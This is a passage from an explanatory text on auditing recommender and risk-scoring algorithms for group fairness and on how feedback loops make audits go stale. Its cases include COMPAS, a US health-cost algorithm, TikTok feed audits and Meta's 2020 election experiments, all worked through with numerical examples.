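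Herlihy and colleagues developed a more flexible version that uses regression. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80, for example, draws on the results for Hispanic patients, women and people over 80, and departs from what these suggest only if the group's own data justify it. In their tests on the diabetes records, for small groups, this method was much more accurate than separate estimates, with margins of error up to 20% narrower.

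Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but the estimate for an unusual group can be badly wrong. If the true error rate in the group of ten is 40%, the estimate of 16.5% misses most of the harm. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found in educational assessments that heavy borrowing increased the error for very small groups when the borrowed data came from people unlike them. Petrova and colleagues' model also adds separate adjustments for a person's age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't represent a preference that appears only in one combination of the three. A similar model of the *Gender Shades* results would have greatly underestimated the errors on darker-skinned women. Auditors should therefore publish each group's raw result and sample size next to the pooled estimate.

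### Groups that nobody named or recorded

The 2 users in the invented feed may differ in age, gender and ethnicity, but unlike the other users, they both click posts they dislike. An auditor who has both clicks and ratings can search for such groups with a clustering program, which puts similar users together, or a decision tree, which keeps splitting users by whichever trait best separates good results from bad.

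A search like this tests a huge number of groups, even if the auditor never looks at most of them. With 20 yes-or-no traits, there are 760 groups defined by a pair of traits, and about 38 of them would pass a 5% test by chance. The usual safeguard is to search one half of the data for groups, then test only those groups on the other half. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health records, fixed its groups this way at the discovery stage and also pooled the estimates. Splitting the data leaves fewer people for each step, which is a serious problem when the group is already rare.

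Sometimes the auditor knows which groups matter but not who belongs to them. They can infer membership from names, photographs or addresses, as Imana and colleagues did when they used counties to estimate the gender of LinkedIn users. Random mistakes in assigning people to groups make the groups' results look more alike than they are. Suppose the system has error rates of 30% and 10% for two groups of equal size, and the auditor assigns 80% of each group correctly. The measured rates will be 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26% and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12.

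The distortion is much worse for a rare group. Among 10,000 users, a program that identifies the invented feed's small group with 95% accuracy would correctly pick out 190 of the 200 members, but it would also pick out 490 of the other 9,800. Only 28% of the people it selected would belong to the group, and their average rating would be 3.4, compared with the group's true rating of 2.

An auditor who infers which group each person belongs to, and knows how often the inference is wrong, can correct for the errors if they are unrelated to how well the system performs, but often they are related. For instance, an auditor who infers race from dialect will mainly identify the Black speakers whose dialect is strongest. A speech recogniser may do worse for them than for Black speakers in general, and the measured gap between groups would then be too large.

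Asking people which group they belong to is usually more accurate than guessing, though some will decline to answer. Barocas and colleagues add that guessing someone's race or gender imposes a label they may reject, and that a dataset recording group membership can harm the people in it. Some people may prefer that nobody carry out the evaluation, even if it would reveal that a system serves them badly.

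## What a difference between groups does and does not show

An auditor who finds a gap between two groups, in a sample large enough to rule out chance, needs further premises to conclude that the system treats the groups unfairly. Further premises are also needed to conclude from the absence of a gap that it doesn't. People seldom state these premises in either case.

An auditor who infers unfairness from a performance gap between two groups has to assume that a fair system would have performed equally well for both, that the test data represent the people the system serves, and that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. Inferring fairness from the absence of a gap requires the last two assumptions, plus the assumption that any unfairness would have shown up in the metric.

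### Different base rates

A fair system may well perform differently for two groups if their base rates differ, meaning that the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose the invented feed learns to tell angry posts apart, and gives each one either a 46% or a 6% chance of a click from a particular user. These predictions are well calibrated in both groups: users click 46% of the posts with the higher prediction and 6% of those with the lower one. Since calm posts get clicks 12% of the time, the feed picks an angry post only if its prediction is 46%. To check the predictions, the company runs a trial in which each group sees 1,000 angry posts, whatever the feed would have picked:

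| | The 98 in every 100 | The 2 in every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a prediction of 46% | 100, of which users click 46 | 600, of which users click 276 |
| Posts with a prediction of 6% | 900, of which users click 54 | 400, of which users click 24 |
| Base rate of clicks | 10% | 30% |
| False positive rate (share of ignored posts that the feed would have picked) | 54 of 900, or 6% | 324 of 700, or 46% |
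| False negative rate (share of clicked posts that the feed would have rejected) | 54 of 100, or 54% | 24 of 300, or 8% |

An auditor would find a gap of 40 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates, but no gap in how often users click the posts that the feed picks, which is 46% in both groups. The feed applies the same rule to everybody, but the small group clicks more angry posts, so the feed picks more of them for that group, including more that users ignore.

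The quantities are tied together by simple algebra. If *b* is the base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of picks that turn out to be right, then

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, however much training data the system has, unless its picks are always right.

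### Four ways for groups to differ

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) works out which gaps between groups to expect from a model that is as accurate as its inputs allow. It uses causal diagrams, in which arrows connect the inputs the model sees, the outcome it predicts and the group a person belongs to. Some unrecorded factor that affects the inputs or the outcome is more common in one group than in another, but group membership itself doesn't directly cause anything.

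In some of the diagrams the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease. In others the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Each kind allows two simple differences between groups, which can also occur together. The table gives an example of each, and shows what the best possible model guarantees if its inputs don't include group membership:

| Difference between the groups | Example | Does the same score mean the same risk in both groups? | Are the error rates equal? |
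|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group smokes more, but smoking is equally dangerous for both | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome shift | Both smoke equally, but one group also breathes dirtier air, which nobody recorded | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms in both | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common in both groups, but its symptoms differ | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

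If the model's inputs include group membership, the same score means the same risk for every group in all four cases, but error rates can still differ between groups in any of them. None of the diagrams guarantees equal performance on every metric, so an auditor should expect gaps even from an excellent model if the data reflect real disparities in health or income.

Under label shift, the absence of a gap can be just as misleading. Suppose that in every group, 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people have a certain symptom, and that a model flags everyone who has it. Its false positive and false negative rates are then both 20% in every group. But a flagged person has an 80% chance of being ill in a group where half the people are ill, and only a 31% chance in a group where 10% are. Doctors who treated everyone flagged would treat many healthy people in the second group, and an audit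 that compared only these error rates would not detect the problem.

Pfohl and colleagues assume that predicting accurately for every group is fair. They warn that this assumption doesn't always hold, because even an accurate prediction can do harm, depending on how people act on it.

### Comparing like with like

An auditor can check whether a known difference between groups explains a gap. Pfohl and colleagues do this by giving some people in the population more weight than others, until the population has the same mix of some characteristic as the group. They then calculate

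T = performance for the group − performance for the reweighted population

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones in every group. Older patients make up 40% of the population but 80% of one group, so the error rate is 18% for the population and 26% for the group. Reweighting the population to match the group's ages raises the population's error rate to 26%, so T is zero and age explains the whole gap. If the group's error rate had been 31%, age would have left 5 percentage points unexplained.

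A model with a T of zero may still do badly on older patients because its developers collected too little data about them, in which case a better model would shrink the gap. Pfohl and colleagues point out that under covariate shift even a very poor model passes this check, provided its inputs don't include group membership and the auditor reweights by those inputs. The auditor also needs to compare the model with a better one, if there is one.

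The researchers tried the method on Californian census records, divided by race and ethnicity. One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and another whether they had public health insurance. Differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between groups for income than for insurance. Information about race and ethnicity also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, so people with the same recorded circumstances probably had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group.

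Leaving race out of a model's inputs adds little safety if the other inputs almost always reveal a person's group, because the best model without race then behaves much like the best model with it.

### Who gets into the data

Selection bias can produce a gap that doesn't exist in the population, or hide one that does. Suppose that among patients who look identical to a model, half of those in each of two groups, A and B, have a disease. A dataset includes 80% of the healthy patients from each group, but only 50% of the ill patients from group A and 25% of those from group B, perhaps because the rest went to other hospitals. In the dataset, 38% of these patients from group A have the disease (0.25 out of 0.65), compared with 24% from group B (0.125 out of 0.525). Pfohl and colleagues used these inclusion rates in one of their simulations.

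A model trained on this dataset with group membership as an input would give members of group B a lower risk, even though they are ill just as often. An auditor who tested it on more data from the same source would find its predictions well calibrated for both groups.

Some auditors test for conditional independence instead of comparing performance. They check whether group membership still helps to predict the outcome among people with the same inputs. Here the test would find that it does, although in the population it doesn't. The test can also miss a real difference. If the true risk were 50% in group A and 67% in group B, the disease would appear in 38% of the dataset's patients from each group.

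The damage depends on what determines who gets into the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depends only on the inputs or on group membership, the best model that uses both still works in the full population. If it depends only on the outcome, the model's predictions will be too high or too low, but a given score will still mean the same risk in each group. This is no longer guaranteed when selection depends on the outcome together with group membership or the inputs, as in the example. An auditor can't tell which case applies from the selected data alone, and has to find out how people came to be in it.

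### A health score that predicted costs

Even when a dataset covers the right people, it can record the wrong outcome for them. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to people with complex health needs. By industry estimates, these algorithms are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

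The researchers compared Black and White patients with similar scores:

| Outcome | Scores compared | Black patients | White patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs the following year | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 | 1.03 |
| Medical costs the following year | Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 | 1.04 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.26 |

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same scores. They had more chronic illnesses and more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Someone who checked the scores only against costs would have found almost no gap between the groups and might have declared the algorithm fair.

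The algorithm's inputs did not include race. The disparity arose because its developers had trained it to predict costs, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poorer patients' difficulty getting to appointments and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. They also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

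In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected only a little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses at each score, 26.9%.

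The best evidence that the choice of target mattered comes from an experiment in which Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way and on the same patients, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness model was modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

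### Testing candidate targets

The same comparison can help an outsider work out what an unknown score predicts. The auditor lists the plausible targets, finds people from different groups who have the same score, and compares the average of each target:

E[target | score, group 1] − E[target | score, group 2]

If the difference between groups is close to zero at every score for one target but large for the others, that target is the most likely one. In the health-care case, the difference is close to zero for costs but large for illness, so costs are the more likely target.

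The method can distinguish between candidate targets only if the relationship between them differs across groups. If hospitals had spent equally on equally ill patients of both races, cost and illness would both have passed. The method can also mislead, because a model doesn't always track its own target equally well in every group. Under outcome shift, for instance, a model trained on illness but without information about race could underestimate illness in one group. A large difference is therefore evidence against a target but doesn't rule it out. Any target that rises and falls with cost, such as the number of procedures on a patient's bills, might also pass if cost does, so this method too can leave rival objectives indistinguishable.

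Obermeyer and colleagues knew that the algorithm's target was cost, so they didn't have to rely on this inference. They also had each patient's score, the insurance claims from which the algorithm calculated it, later costs, and health records with diagnoses and laboratory results. Most outsiders lack nearly all of this. Someone with only the scores and health records would have found the disparity but could only have guessed at its cause.

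For the invented feed, an auditor would need the feed's score for each post, and the clicks and ratings from users who saw that post. If posts with equal scores got equally many clicks in two groups but different ratings, clicks would be a more likely target than ratings.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica, in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as higher risk. Its main tables cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants:

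| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the unequal error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disagreed, arguing that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. COMPAS could not have met both standards with such different base rates. If its higher-risk ratings had been equally reliable for both groups, and it had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, then by the formula above the false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, compared with the actual ratio of 1.9.

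Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in its dataset. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error rates hardly change, because ProPublica calculated them separately for people who reoffended and people who didn't. But the share of defendants rated higher-risk who reoffend depends on how many people in the dataset reoffended. If the error rates stay the same, that share falls from 61% to about 52%. The mistake therefore weakens the figures for how reliable the ratings were, but not ProPublica's well-known finding of a gap in error rates between Black and white defendants.

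ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes, the current charge and later reoffending. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than White ones to get a higher-risk score.

The best-known reply to the regression concerns age. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018; journal version 2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct part of the secret formula. As they read Northpointe's guide for practitioners, each extra year of age should lower the raw score by the same amount. They plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier offences or other risk factors. The effect of age was a curve, with these lowest scores falling by 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that.

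The Black defendants were younger than the White defendants, with a median age of 27 compared with 33, so a regression that models the effect of age wrongly can attribute part of it to race. ProPublica's published model divides defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so it doesn't contain the straight line for age that Rudin and colleagues argue caused this error.

The objection still holds in a weaker form, because the age bands are wide. Rudin and colleagues estimate that age alone makes a 25-year-old's raw score about 0.8 points higher than a 45-year-old's, yet ProPublica's model puts both in the same band. If the Black defendants in that band were younger on average than the White ones, some of the apparent effect of race was an effect of age. How much would have to be measured, and the model's error about the shape of the age effect doesn't by itself show that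 the whole 45% would disappear.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the effect of age from the COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Including race improved the predictions only slightly. In one type of model, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

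That evidence is less reassuring than it looks, because typical error is a poor measure of a difference between groups. If two equally large groups differ by *d* points on average, ignoring the difference adds d²/4 to a model's mean squared error. Here the mean squared error falls by 0.520² − 0.506², or about 0.014, which would correspond to a difference of 0.24 points. For a defendant under 33, that is about as much as the score changes over four years of age. The difference need not come from race itself, since the researchers had no answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use that feed into the score, and those answers may differ between the groups.

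Rudin and colleagues' simplest test is more convincing. A rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants and a false negative rate about 10 points higher for White defendants. Error rates can therefore differ between groups even when a rule doesn't use race. But COMPAS's gaps were about twice as large, so age alone probably doesn't explain them. Rudin and colleagues think age and criminal history together might.

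Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description, and that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that they were right about the curve. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the score's relation to criminal history became somewhat clearer, which weakens their earlier suggestion that COMPAS makes little use of criminal history.

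Rudin and colleagues blame much of the confusion on the secrecy of the formula. Publishing it would show how COMPAS uses age and criminal history and which of the other questions affect the score. It would not settle which kind of error matters more, or whether courts should detain people partly for being young when any policy aimed at young people will affect more Black defendants. In a comment that Rudin and colleagues answer, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a secret one.

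The data remain in dispute because they record arrests rather than crimes. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups commit another crime, and that the police arrest 80% of the offenders in the first group and 60% in the second. The recorded rates will be 40% and 30%, so a score that predicts arrests accurately will rate the first group as riskier even though both groups reoffend equally often. Comparing the groups on arrests and on crimes could show which of the two COMPAS tracks more evenly, as the same method did for costs and illness, but nobody has a record of the crimes that never led to an arrest.

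## How learning from users makes an audit out of date

Barenstein could recheck ProPublica's COMPAS figures three years later because the scores and court records were still the same. An auditor who returns to a feed after three years will find different posts and users, and probably a different policy. Even if the original finding was correct, it may no longer describe the feed.

### What has to stay the same

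A past audit describes the present system only if four conditions hold, and learning from users can break all of them:

| Condition | How learning from users can break it |
|---|---|
| The policy is the same as during the audit | The company retrains it on new clicks |
| The users and the content are the same | People who dislike the feed leave, and writers produce more of what it promotes |
| The auditor's accounts resemble real ones | Real users build up long histories and new habits, which test accounts lack |
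| The audit did not itself change the system | The feed also learns from the test accounts' clicks |

In control feedback, the policy stays fixed but responds to a longer history. This doesn't make a finding about the policy out of date, but it may do so for a finding about what a particular user sees.

On a large platform, a few test accounts seldom affect what other people see, but they can matter where the system has little data. Suppose the invented feed has not yet learned to personalise. It shows everyone calm posts because they get a click rate of 12%, while angry posts would average 10.4% without the test accounts. To keep these estimates up to date, it occasionally tries out an angry post. If test accounts make up 1.8% of the views of these trial posts and click every one, the average for angry posts rises just above 12%. The test accounts' clicks will then cause the feed to switch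 everybody to angry posts at the next update, which is the kind of behaviour the audit was meant to detect.

### One audit, before and after an update

Suppose instead that nobody interferes with the feed. An auditor tests whether it treats the two groups alike, and will pass it if their shares of angry posts differ by less than 5 percentage points. Assume, in the auditor's favour, that the auditor knows who belongs to which group and leaves out the trial posts. The feed passes because it predicts that all users click alike and shows everyone calm posts.

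Over the next few months, each user sees 50 trial posts. Most people click about 5 of them, but the 2 users in every 100 click about 15. The company then updates the feed so that it estimates click rates for each user separately, and the auditor repeats the test:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Angry posts shown to the 98 | 0% | 0% |
| Angry posts shown to the 2 | 0% | 100% |
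| Average rating from the 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Click rate for the whole feed | 12% | 12.36% |
| Result of the audit | Pass | Fail |

The users, the posts and the training signal have not changed. The company's own figures show only a small rise in clicks, which it would probably regard as an improvement.

A finding about the feed's objective would have lasted longer than a finding about its behaviour. The feed maximised clicks throughout, even though the update made the finding that it showed nobody angry posts false overnight. Before the update, however, the auditor could not tell whether the feed maximised clicks or ratings, since either objective would have led it to show everyone calm posts. The change in what the feed showed after the update was the first evidence about its objective.

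### Models fitted to data they helped create

The new policy produces new clicks, and the company will train the next policy on them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (*Performative Prediction*, 2020) worked out where such a loop can lead. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

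They write θ for a model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's predictions are from what happens. At each retraining, the company chooses the model that would have done best on the data from the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(Z; θ) on data Z from D(θₜ)

Their simplest example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics applies to a streaming service that shows each user a "match" percentage for football programmes. Suppose half the users are fans. If the service showed everyone a match of 50%, fans would watch 60% of these programmes and other users would watch 40%. Each point above 50 in the displayed match raises the share that users watch by 0.2 points, and each point below 50 lowers it by the same amount.

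The first model shows everyone 50%, and fans watch 60%. The company retrains the model to show fans 60%, and they watch 62%. The next version shows 62%, and they watch 62.4%. The numbers settle at 62.5%, where the prediction matches what fans do. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, because retraining on the data the model produces gives the same model.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one, even by the company's own measure. The best model is the one with the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

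best θ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(Z; θ) on data Z from D(θ)

With squared error as the loss, the best model for the streaming service would show fans 66.7%, although they would then watch only 63.3%. Its average loss is 0.2333, compared with 0.2344 at the stable point. The exaggeration makes the predictions slightly wrong, but it also moves people further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict. The model is best only by the company's loss, which does not measure what viewers would want.

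Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved, and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in people's behaviour. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also give conditions under which every stable point is close to the best one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that without such conditions, stable points can be far from the best one.

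If a feed had reached a stable point, an audit of it could stay valid for a long time. But the theory assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the company uses it, and an election or a new fashion would break that assumption. Stability doesn't guarantee good service either. The bank's model could settle at a point where the applicants it charges most default exactly as often as it predicts, so someone who checked its predictions against the outcomes would find nothing wrong.

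### When badly served users leave

People can also respond to a bad system by giving it up. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when they do and the company keeps retraining for the lowest average error. In their model, the number of users λ in group *k* changes in each round as follows:

λₖ(next round) = λₖ(this round) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

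Rₖ is the group's average loss, such as its error rate. The share of users who stay, ν(Rₖ), falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

Suppose a speech recogniser has 9,000 users from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority, with error rates of 10% and 30%. Each month, the share of each group that quits equals its error rate, while 900 people from the majority and 100 from the minority join. The majority stays at 9,000, but the minority shrinks towards 333. The next model may serve the minority even worse because fewer of its members are in the training data. If the minority's error rate rises to 40%, the group will shrink towards 250.

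Over the same period, the average error rate across users falls from 12% to 10.8% because fewer of them belong to the badly served group. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) notes this effect when discussing the model. A company that tracked only the average would think its product was improving.

The process can start even if the groups are equal. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups of the same size began with similarly high accuracy. By chance, one group then supplied slightly less data, and retraining favoured the other. After 500 rounds, the group with less data had almost vanished from the data and was getting poor results. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that equal service can be unstable if improving the system for one group makes it sufficiently worse for another.

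They also tested the idea on people, though less directly. They asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets using an autocomplete program, then rate it and say whether they would keep using it. Half copied tweets in African-American English and half in standard American English. The researchers used the answers to calculate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink. Training for the lowest average error would have kept about 70% of the African-American English group. A method that gives more weight to people with high losses, without needing to know their group, would have kept 85%.

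This is only modest evidence that the loop happens in practice. Nobody in the experiment left a service, and people who copy a tweet in African-American English don't necessarily speak it.

Suppose the 2 users in the invented feed get tired of angry posts and quit. The average rating rises from 3.96 to 4, and the gap between groups disappears. The feed, which passed the audit before the update and failed it afterwards, would now pass again. An auditor can guard against this by also surveying people who have left.

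### Repeating the TikTok audits

Several teams have audited TikTok's "For You" feed in similar ways, so comparing their results helps show how well findings last. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, compared pairs of automated accounts in the summer of 2021. One account in each pair followed creators, liked videos or watched some for longer, while its twin only scrolled. Following had the strongest effect on the feed, then liking, then viewing time. They warned that their findings might be accurate only for a short period, because TikTok keeps changing its algorithm. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used five bots and the records of 347 real users, and also found that liking and following mattered most.

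In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated these audits in January and February 2025, more than three years after the first. They tested 17 scenarios, each with a pair of new accounts that scrolled through 250 videos per session in four sessions about a day apart. One account was the control, and in most scenarios the other differed in location or in what it watched, liked or followed.

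The work took roughly nine person-months. One earlier team's published code was missing essential parts, and the other's was no longer online. TikTok's web pages had changed since 2021 and changed again during the study. The 2021 accounts had been given an interest in a sports event that was long over, so the researchers had to choose new interests. TikTok banned five of the new accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

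This time, watching videos for longer had the strongest effect, ahead of following. Liking had a clear effect only when an account consistently liked videos on the same topics. In the earlier audits, watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference, but in 2025 an account that watched videos on its chosen topics four times over received noticeably more of them.

These conclusions depend heavily on the metric. One of the metrics was popularity: as a feed becomes more personal, it should move from videos that are popular with everyone to niche ones, so the average number of plays should fall. The table shows the change from the first 125 videos to the last 125:

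| What the active account did | Change in plays, active account | Change in plays, control |
|---|---|---|
| Liked videos or followed creators at random | −67% | −18% |
| Liked or followed according to set interests | −64% | −66% |
| Watched random videos for longer | −2% | −38% |
| Watched videos on set interests for longer | −70% | −64% |

By this measure, random likes and follows had by far the largest effect, and watching random videos for longer appeared to make the feed less personal. The researchers' other main metric was how often two videos had matching hashtags, and there only longer watching made an account's feed less like its control's, by 1 to 2 percentage points. With so few accounts, these small differences are weak evidence for a new ranking of the actions.

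The metric also affected the findings on location. When the researchers measured the proportion of hashtags that two videos shared, American accounts' feeds were around ten times as similar to one another as to feeds in most other countries. When one shared hashtag was enough to count as a match, the similarity was 80% to 90% among American accounts and about 65% between countries.

Mosnar and colleagues then requested the accounts' data from TikTok under European data protection law. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok's recommender may therefore not have used these actions, in which case they would seem to have little effect however much weight it normally gives them. The earlier audits also had problems, such as accounts that watched the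 videos they were supposed to be interested in for less time than the others. The results have changed since 2021, but it isn't clear how much of the change is due to TikTok's algorithm.

### What the TikTok audits of 2026 add

Those audits used TikTok's website, but about two-thirds of its traffic comes from mobile devices. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) audited the mobile app and found a way to copy accounts. They recorded the messages in which the app reported what an account had watched, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them to TikTok. In a test, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original. Auditors can use such copies to come close to replaying one account's history with a single thing changed.

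Looking at a feed can also change it, because TikTok learns from every video that an account watches or skips. To test the copies, the researchers therefore requested the next 200 videos without reporting any viewing to TikTok.

The main experiment had 15 runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each run, one account first searched for the topic and watched 25 videos on it. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The topic made up 38% to 44.5% of these videos, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything. Copies of the account then went through another 200 videos, rejecting the topic either by skipping its videos or by marking them "Not Interested". Marking reduced the topic's share of the feed significantly more than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs.

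In the last stage, some of the copies started watching the topic again. In 11 of the 15 runs, those that had skipped it earlier received significantly more of it than copies that kept rejecting it. For those that had marked it, this happened in only 5 runs. An auditor who had stopped after the second stage would have learned that users can push a topic out of their feed, but not how easily it can return. A fixed policy could produce all of these results, so they are evidence that an individual's feed can change quickly, but not that TikTok's policy changes quickly.

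In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) studied viewing histories donated by 100 TikTok users. A program sorted 2.65 million videos into 100 clusters by content. On a typical day, a user spent about half their viewing time on five clusters, but about four of those five were different the next day. Even an accurate description of what someone watches can therefore be out of date within a day.

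Masood and colleagues also found that the videos shown after a like or a share were less similar to the liked or shared video than those shown before it. They treat this as evidence against the popular belief that a like immediately reshapes the feed. But people may be most likely to like a video after seeing several similar ones, in which case the next videos would tend to be less similar even if the like had some effect. Copied accounts could help measure that effect in a way that donated histories can't.

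The researchers finished collecting and analysing their data before a US entity took over TikTok and before new terms of service took effect on 22 January 2026. The study's findings may already have been out of date when it was published that April.

### Facebook's emergency changes in 2020

A company can also change its policy by hand during a study. Meta worked with academics on experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had unusually good terms, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and could not censor the findings.

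In one of the experiments, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They expected this to reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, but it had no detectable effect on political opinions. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which seemed to show that the algorithm protected people from misinformation.

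In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the study had not reported 63 emergency "break-glass" changes Meta made to the ranked feed during the experiment. Meta intended the changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using another Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. The shift towards trustworthy sources began on election day, 3 November, and lasted until 8 March 2021.

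The Wall Street Journal had reported on the emergency measures in October 2020, as Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* points out, but the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the changes. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different if they had replaced Facebook's ranking with something other than a chronological feed, but that doesn't answer the objection that Facebook's own ranking changed during the experiment.

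By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could explain between about a fifth and nearly half of the gap between the two feeds. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length contained about 59, or 40.9% fewer. If the changes had reduced that number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would have contained about 78 without them, or 22% fewer than the chronological feed. If they had this effect only from 3 November, which is a little over half of the experiment, the difference without them would have been about 32%. On these figures, Facebook's normal algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

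The calculation assumes the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, which Bagchi and colleagues could not establish. They also defined untrustworthy content differently from Guess and colleagues. They add that election misinformation may have surged at the time, in which case the changes may have had a larger effect than 24%.

Random assignment made the comparison between the two feeds fair for that autumn, but it couldn't ensure that Facebook's algorithm then was representative of its algorithm at other times. Bagchi and colleagues observe that researchers registered their plans in advance, while platforms don't register even major changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could temporarily improve its feed, although Bagchi and colleagues don't claim that Meta did.

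### Following tastes or changing them

Suppose that over a year the invented feed's small group grows from 2 users in 100 to 6. A bitter election may have changed people's tastes, and the feed followed. Or the trial posts may have got some people into the habit of clicking angry posts, and the feed then gave them more. In both cases, angry posts and clicks on them would rise together in the logs.

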